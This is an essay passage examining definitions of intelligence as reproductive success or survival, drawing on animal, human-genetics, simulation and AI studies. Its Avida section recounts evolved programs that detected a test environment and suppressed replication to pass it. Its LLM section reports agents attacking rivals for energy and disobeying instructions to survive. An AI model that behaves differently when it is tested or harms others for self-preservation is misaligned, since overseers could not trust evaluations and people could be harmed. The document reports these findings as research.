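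The effect on whole species is less clear. *Slowly but Surely* notes that large-brained primates and birds have more stable populations, which should lower their risk of extinction. But Klotz cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues in which large-brained mammals were more at risk of extinction, because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Both could be right, since a large brain may help animals survive a bad winter, while slow breeding makes it hard for them to recover from years of hunting.

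The effect can even change from year to year within one species. Jaatinen, Møller and Öst (2019), in *Annual variation in predation risk is related to the direction of selection*, studied nesting eider ducks and used head size to estimate brain size. Females with relatively large heads survived better in years when predators were a serious threat, and those with smaller heads survived better in safer years. If intelligence were the same as fitness, the same ducks would have ranked as more intelligent in some years and less intelligent in others, depending on the threat from predators.

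### Education scores and family size in humans

Humans take more cognitive tests than any other species, and some countries keep good records of their children. One line of research uses polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants:

S = Σ βᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the strength of the variant's statistical link with years of schooling in an earlier study. Each variant has a tiny effect.

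In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues compared such scores with the family histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the association was stronger in women. It remained after the researchers accounted for how much schooling people had received, so time spent at university does not fully explain it. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. Icelanders' schooling increased greatly over the same period, because schools and opportunities changed much faster than genes.

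David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui found a similar pattern in 2022 among about 410,000 British people. Scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The association was strongest among poorer people and those who had children young, and it reversed among older parents. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui attribute this to the income parents lose when they take time away from work. People who can earn more lose more, although higher earnings also make children easier to afford.

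These scores predict schooling rather than intelligence, and schooling also depends on health, persistence, interests and money. In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues estimated that skills other than cognitive ability account for 57% of the genetic influence on education. The scores also pick up some effects of upbringing. Kong and colleagues showed in 2018 that genetic variants that parents carry but do not pass on predict their children's schooling, with about 30% of the effect of the variants they do pass on, so the parents' genes must affect the home in which the child grows up. The scores predict little about any one person and work less well in populations unlike those in which researchers developed them.

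Direct tests of ability can give the opposite result. In 2019 Martin Kolk and Kieran Barclay linked the military intelligence test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 to the number of children they had. Men with higher scores had more children on average. When they compared brothers, which removes many differences in family background, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with average scores, and those in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

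The Icelandic and Swedish results are compatible, because they concern different measures and countries, and the Swedish results cover only men. But they make it hard to equate intelligence with reproductive success. The number of children people have depends on wages, contraception, childcare and whether they find a partner, all of which can change within a generation. If the number of children were the measure of intelligence, a new childcare policy could change which people were more intelligent without changing anyone's abilities.

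### Mayr, Sagan and the rarity of high intelligence

In 1995, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated the evolutionary value of intelligence in the newsletter Bioastronomy News, while discussing whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations. Sagan argued that being clever is generally an advantage, so intelligence should evolve on many planets. Mayr replied that useful traits tend to evolve repeatedly. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, but the kind of intelligence that can build a civilisation has evolved only once, despite perhaps 50 billion splits of one species into two. Mayr concluded that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or high intelligence is extremely difficult to evolve.

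If high intelligence is rare because selection does not favour it, clever animals do not usually leave more descendants. But if it is rare just because it is difficult to evolve, it might be very useful to any species that gets it. An elephant's trunk, for example, is almost unique, and elephants would do badly without it. The rarity of high intelligence therefore cannot show how much it helps the animals that have it.

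In *The Astrobiological Cat*, Slijepcevic gives a stronger version of Mayr's argument and rejects it as false. In this version, it is better in evolution to be stupid than smart, since bacteria survive planetary catastrophes while human technology creates new dangers. Slijepcevic objects that many biologists consider bacteria intelligent in the sense of "integrated problem solving". But Mayr was asking whether the kind of intelligence that builds radio telescopes helps a species to last. Bacteria have lasted without that kind, so changing the definition of intelligence doesn't answer him.

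### Mass extinctions and the age of lineages

Klotz's August 2026 paper adds evidence on the same question from mass extinctions, which he treats as natural experiments. The asteroid impact that killed off *T. rex* wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and to live in burrows or water. The surviving mammals had modest brains, and brain size increased in several mammal groups only afterwards, when the dinosaurs' disappearance had left room for new ways of life. After the even larger extinction 252 million years ago, small animals with flexible diets and metabolisms again did best.

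This is good evidence that an animal can survive a catastrophe without being especially clever. It is weaker evidence that cleverness doesn't help, because no species alive at the time had general intelligence, the kind we most want to know about. Smaller differences in brains may have mattered. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues described a skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed bird from before the impact, and suggested that a larger forebrain helped the ancestors of living birds survive when birds like *Ichthyornis* died out.

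Klotz also argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. But cyanobacteria may have endangered themselves much earlier, without any intelligence. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed much of the methane that was keeping the Earth warm, and so helped cause an ice age that covered most of the planet. Unlike cyanobacteria, people can foresee such dangers. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, to test how to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Klotz accepts that intelligence might prevent extinctions in this way, but thinks it has so far created risks faster than ways to reduce them.

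A more basic problem is that Klotz compares the age of one species, humans, with the age of a whole group of species with similar bodies, horseshoe crabs. Humans, horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria all descend from the same early life, so their lineages are equally old, but horseshoe crabs have kept their body plan for a long time. It would be fairer to compare single species, or groups of similar breadth, such as horseshoe crabs and mammals.

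Klotz allows for other measures of success and acknowledges that looking only at surviving groups leaves out all the simple organisms that died out. He also concedes that the human record is too short to settle the matter. Suppose a typical mammal species lasts a million years on average and has the same risk of extinction every year. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years, the present age of *Homo sapiens*. A species with a tenth of that risk would have a 97% chance. *Homo sapiens* would probably have lasted this long either way, so its survival is weak evidence about whether intelligence has made it safer. We also cannot tell from its survival whether the risk has risen since 1945.

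### Could the tests be measuring the wrong thing?

In the fly and guppy experiments, researchers measured learning separately from offspring number and survival, and the results sometimes moved in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that learning and reproductive success are different quantities, because one quantity could not have two different values for the same fish.

Intelligence may still have evolved because it often helped animals to reproduce. Eyesight evolved for that reason too, yet cave fish lost their eyes over many generations in the dark, where eyes use energy and bring no benefit. This doesn't mean that eyesight never helped fish, or that a sighted fish in a cave sees badly because it has few young. The grasshoppers, the guppies that escaped the cichlid and Dunlap and Stephens's flies all suggest that learning can benefit animals in the right conditions, which would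 not need testing if intelligence were the same thing as reproductive success.

A defender can answer that the tests measure the wrong thing, because remembering which jelly was bitter is a small part of what a fly does. Competing for food as larvae is also behavior, so perhaps the flies bred for learning became better at one task, worse at another, and less intelligent overall. Scientists do sometimes correct everyday judgments in this way. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden fence on a winter morning, but we accept that they are at the same temperature when we measure them with a thermometer.

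We trust it partly because physics explains the mistake, which arises because metal carries heat away from the hand faster than wood does. Counting offspring doesn't explain in this way why a fly that learns quickly only seems intelligent. The count also includes effects that have little to do with behaviour, such as a guppy's smaller gut. A defender could leave these out and count only the offspring that an animal gains through its policy, as the grasshopper experiment tried to do with growth. But the result would still depend on the surroundings. Grasshoppers whose food changed colour, taste and position at random had the same ability to learn as the others but gained nothing from it.

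## Survival as a test of intelligence in simulations and AI systems

In a computer simulation, researchers can inspect every rule an agent follows and rerun its life in different surroundings. They can therefore check how much its long life or many copies depend on the agent itself.

### Length of life as a score

*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (Frosini, 2008) defines an entity's intelligence as the length of its life. The entity lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Frosini's example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is on or off. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are.

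The grid doesn't mark where one thing ends and another begins, so Frosini adds an observer. At each step, the observer either turns the grid's state into separate descriptions of the entity and its environment or reports that the entity is absent. Frosini defines an entity as an unbroken run of steps at which the observer finds it, and its intelligence as the number of steps in that run minus one.

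The entity in the example is a glider, a pattern of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. It is heading for a block of four cells. The observer finds the glider at steps 0 to 14 but not at step 15, after the collision, so the glider's intelligence is 14.

If a glider is scored by how long it survives before hitting a block, the score mostly reflects how far away the block was. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, notes that a glider in an empty grid repeats the same cycle forever, so it would have no finite score. Beer also tested gliders against all 2^24 (about 16.8 million) possible states of the 24 cells around them and found that more than 99.5% of those states were lethal. The glider follows the same rules in every case. A block that nothing hits never changes, so it would outlast any glider that runs into something.

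Removing the observer does not eliminate these odd results. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul's *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* distinguishes limits on survival that a modeller imposes, such as a minimum level of some chemical, from limits that arise from how the individual works. It calculates the second kind exactly for a glider and the two layers of cells around it. The glider lasts another step in only about one in 790 of the possible arrangements. The calculation shows when a glider will die without relying on anyone's opinion, but the answer still depends on what surrounds the glider.

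Frosini expected readers to object that intelligence is more than how long something survives. Frosini replies that those who think no mathematical definition could work are in effect saying science cannot study intelligence. To those who dislike only this definition, Frosini replies that we have to choose a suitable world in which to measure the lifetime. We would judge a chess player in a world where the dangers are the opponent's moves, not by their metabolism. Similarly, although a sequoia usually outlives a man, Frosini suggests comparing them in a world where they compete directly and the man could easily destroy the tree.

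This deals with the sequoia, but it makes "lifetime" another word for success at a goal, since surviving at chess just means not losing. Whoever chooses the world therefore chooses the goal. Frosini wants the dangers to be what humans consider problems, which brings back the human standard that the fitness definition was supposed to avoid. Direct competition is not a reliable test of intelligence either, since cholera bacteria can kill a person.

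Frosini uses the definition to prove that any sufficiently intelligent entity must appear contradictory, meaning that it behaves differently in situations that look the same to the observer. Suppose the observer can distinguish only k combinations of entity and environment. An entity with an intelligence above k must then be in the same apparent situation twice. If the entity and its environment both behaved the same way each time, they would repeat the same cycle forever. But the entity eventually dies, so if the environment is predictable, the entity must have behaved differently.

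The proof does not depend on anything we would normally call intelligence. A candle is also contradictory to an observer who sees only the flame, because it looks the same minute after minute and then goes out. Frosini could answer that a human observer would know about the wax. But then whether the candle is contradictory depends on what the observer knows, and we can't infer anything about the candle's intelligence from how long it burns.

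### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Self-copying programs are more like living things than gliders are, because they mutate and compete as well as reproduce. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida, a world for such programs, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, a program in Avida that completes a task, such as adding two numbers, can receive extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster.

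*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts. It describes how Ofria tried to stop computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, in order to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

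Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the system let them into the main population, where they copied themselves quickly.

Ofria's first solution was to give the test the same random mix of inputs as the main population. The programs then evolved to do the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then use the task to copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

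A 50% risk of deletion can be worth taking for a mutation that speeds up growth. Suppose a mutant faces the test once, its exact copies do not, and its line grows 10% more per generation than its rivals. After ten generations, a line that passed is about 2.6 times as large as it would have been without the mutation. Half of such lines fail the test, so the average across all of them, including those that failed, is about 1.3 times the size of a line without the mutation.

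Under the fitness definition, stopping at the right moment made the programs more intelligent because it raised their expected fitness. The programs needed only a rule that linked certain inputs to stopping. They did not have to recognise a test and deliberately do badly in order to pass, which would seem clever in a person. Mutation produced the rule and the deletions favoured it, much as selection changed the response of Tagkopoulos's bacteria to warmth, so the response was adaptive even though no individual program learned it. The programs that did tasks at random are an even clearer case, because they gained fitness without detecting the test.

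Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment intended to evolve learning. Simulated agents encountered food and poison, and the researchers changed which objects were poisonous each generation so that no agent could inherit knowledge of which to eat. Some of the most successful neural networks ignored almost everything they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other object. Randomising the order solved the problem.

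In the original order, such a network could be as fit as one that had learned to recognise poison. Telling them apart required a different environment, which supports testing agents in many environments, as the Legg-Hutter measure does.

Fitness in Avida can also depend on how little mutations harm a program, not only on how well it does its tasks. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* explains that when mutation rates are high, populations that copy themselves slowly can displace faster ones if mutations do the slower ones less harm.

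### Language models in a world where they can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and died when it had none left. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive. Masumori and Ikegami were studying survival behaviour rather than measuring intelligence, but their results show what a survival score would reward.

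In one test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and no source of food. An agent could survive for 20 steps by standing still or ten by moving constantly, and it could gain energy by killing the other agent. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83%. If survival time were the measure of intelligence, attacking would be the more intelligent choice. But GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game, even though the new wording did not make the model less able.

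In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 always obeyed. When it led through lethal poison, GPT-4.1 still always obeyed, but GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4o did better if success means staying alive, and GPT-4.1 did better if it means following instructions. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests few trials, so the exact differences between models may not be reliable.

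Agents also collected two to three times as much energy when they received positions as coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. The agents given coordinates would rank as more intelligent on a survival score, although the difference is more like that between good and bad eyesight.

### Counting failures in the Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, start from natural selection but do not measure lifespan. They imagine the members of a species queuing outside a room. Each one goes in, answers a question and vanishes if the answer is wrong. The species passes if one of them answers correctly before the queue runs out.

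Their actual measure, the Survival Game, has no limit on the number of attempts. A subject keeps trying until it finds the correct solution, and X is the number of failures before it does. X can vary from one version of a task to another. The smaller its mean and variance, the more intelligent the subject is at that task. There are three levels:

- **Limited:** the mean and the variance are both infinite.
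- **Capable:** the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.
- **Autonomous:** the mean and the variance are both finite.

A mean can be infinite even if the subject always succeeds in the end. Suppose the number of failures is always 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two, and each number is half as likely as the one before. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One failure contributes 1 × 1/2 to the mean, two failures contribute 2 × 1/4, and four contribute 4 × 1/8. Each possibility adds another half, so the total grows without limit. The result changes if long runs of failures are rarer:

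| Probability of each number, compared with the one before | Mean | Variance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Infinite | Infinite | Limited |
| One third | 2 | Infinite | Capable |
| One fifth | 1.33 | 2.22 | Autonomous |

At least half the time, each of the three subjects fails only once, so its level depends on how badly it does in its worst cases. Zhan and colleagues consider this an advantage for tasks such as driving, where errors are dangerous.

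Real tasks have a limited number of possible answers, so the mean number of failures is always finite for a subject that tries each answer once. Zhan and colleagues treat it as infinite when the subject does little better than trying every possibility. In practice, they look at how quickly the probability of x failures falls as x grows. A subject is Autonomous if this probability falls faster than 1/x³ and Limited if it falls more slowly than 1/x². They placed a simple program for recognising handwritten digits at the Limited level. Its mean is treated as infinite because the probability falls so slowly, although with ten digits to choose from the program could never fail more than nine times.

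The Survival Game counts failed attempts rather than descendants, so it can rank surviving species that the plain fitness definition treats as equal. Suppose two species of a million individuals face the same question. The third individual answers correctly in one species, and the 900,000th does in the other. Both species survive, but the number of failures, X, is 2 for the first and 899,999 for the second. Having more individuals does not in itself improve the score, so prolific species have no automatic advantage.

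The measure thus avoids both the triviality objection and the ranking objection, but only because it no longer counts reproduction. It also gives full credit for inherited answers. A bacterium born with the right response has no failures, so it scores the same as an animal that works out the answer before its first attempt.

### Passing natural selection by blind trial

Zhan and colleagues base their measure on the premise that passing natural selection shows that a subject has the intelligence to operate on its own. Their imaginary room, where a species passes if any member answers a question correctly, is a good test of this premise. If each member guesses blindly and has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, a species of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of passing. A species of ten million has a 99.995% chance, although its members are no better at answering the question.

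Bacteria can survive in much the same way. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) added the antibiotic streptomycin to small populations and to large ones with about seven times as many cells. Only 3 of the 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. Resistant mutants had spread in the populations that recovered. A larger population is more likely to contain or produce such a mutant, and no cell has to find a solution.

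Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, analyse this kind of survival mathematically. Suppose a population of N individuals shrinks by a fraction r each generation, and mutations that could save it arise at a rate of u per individual. About N × u / r mutants appear before the population dies out. Each has a probability of about 2(s − r) of escaping early loss by chance, where s is the mutation's advantage. The probability that a new mutation saves the population is therefore about:

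1 − exp(−2(s − r) × N × u / r)

If r is 1%, s is 2% and u is one in a million, a population of 10,000 has a 2% chance of being saved. A population of a million has an 86% chance, even though its individuals are the same.

The Survival Game's scoring handles blind guessing better than its premise that natural selection is a test of intelligence. Zhan and colleagues left population size out of the score because researchers might disagree about what size is appropriate. As a result, both species of blind guessers get the same poor score, an average of about a million failures. But one of them nearly always passes natural selection and the other hardly ever does, so passing cannot reliably indicate what the Survival Game measures.

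### The forecast of early 2025

Zhan and colleagues tested AI systems on images, search, recommendations and language, and placed most of them at the Limited level. For language models, they supplied a question and the start of a human answer, and counted how many words the model rated as more likely than the human's next word, instead of having it keep trying whole answers. A model that gave a higher probability to "therefore" where the person had written "so" could be marked as failing without having made a mistake. Zhan and colleagues assume that failures to match a particular answer are proportional to failures to find any correct one, but acknowledge that they have not verified this.

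By this count, the models did better at competition mathematics than at primary-school arithmetic. This odd result may be partly due to the method, since the arithmetic answers were just numbers, while competition solutions also contain many routine words that are easy to predict.

For their forecast, Zhan and colleagues compared language models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Larger models generally had fewer long runs of failures, and extending this trend in a straight line put the Autonomous level at about 10^18 parameters for structured tasks such as mathematics and coding, and at about 10^26 for general language. If models started at a trillion parameters and doubled in size every 18 months, they would reach the first size in about 30 years and the second in about 70.

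This was a view from early 2025, and AI systems have since made rapid progress on structured tasks. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems later solved open problems in mathematics, and they now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI therefore did not need another 30 years of growth in model size to solve hard mathematical problems and complete long programming tasks. However, these results do not measure failures the way the Survival Game does, so they do not show that any model has reached the Autonomous level.
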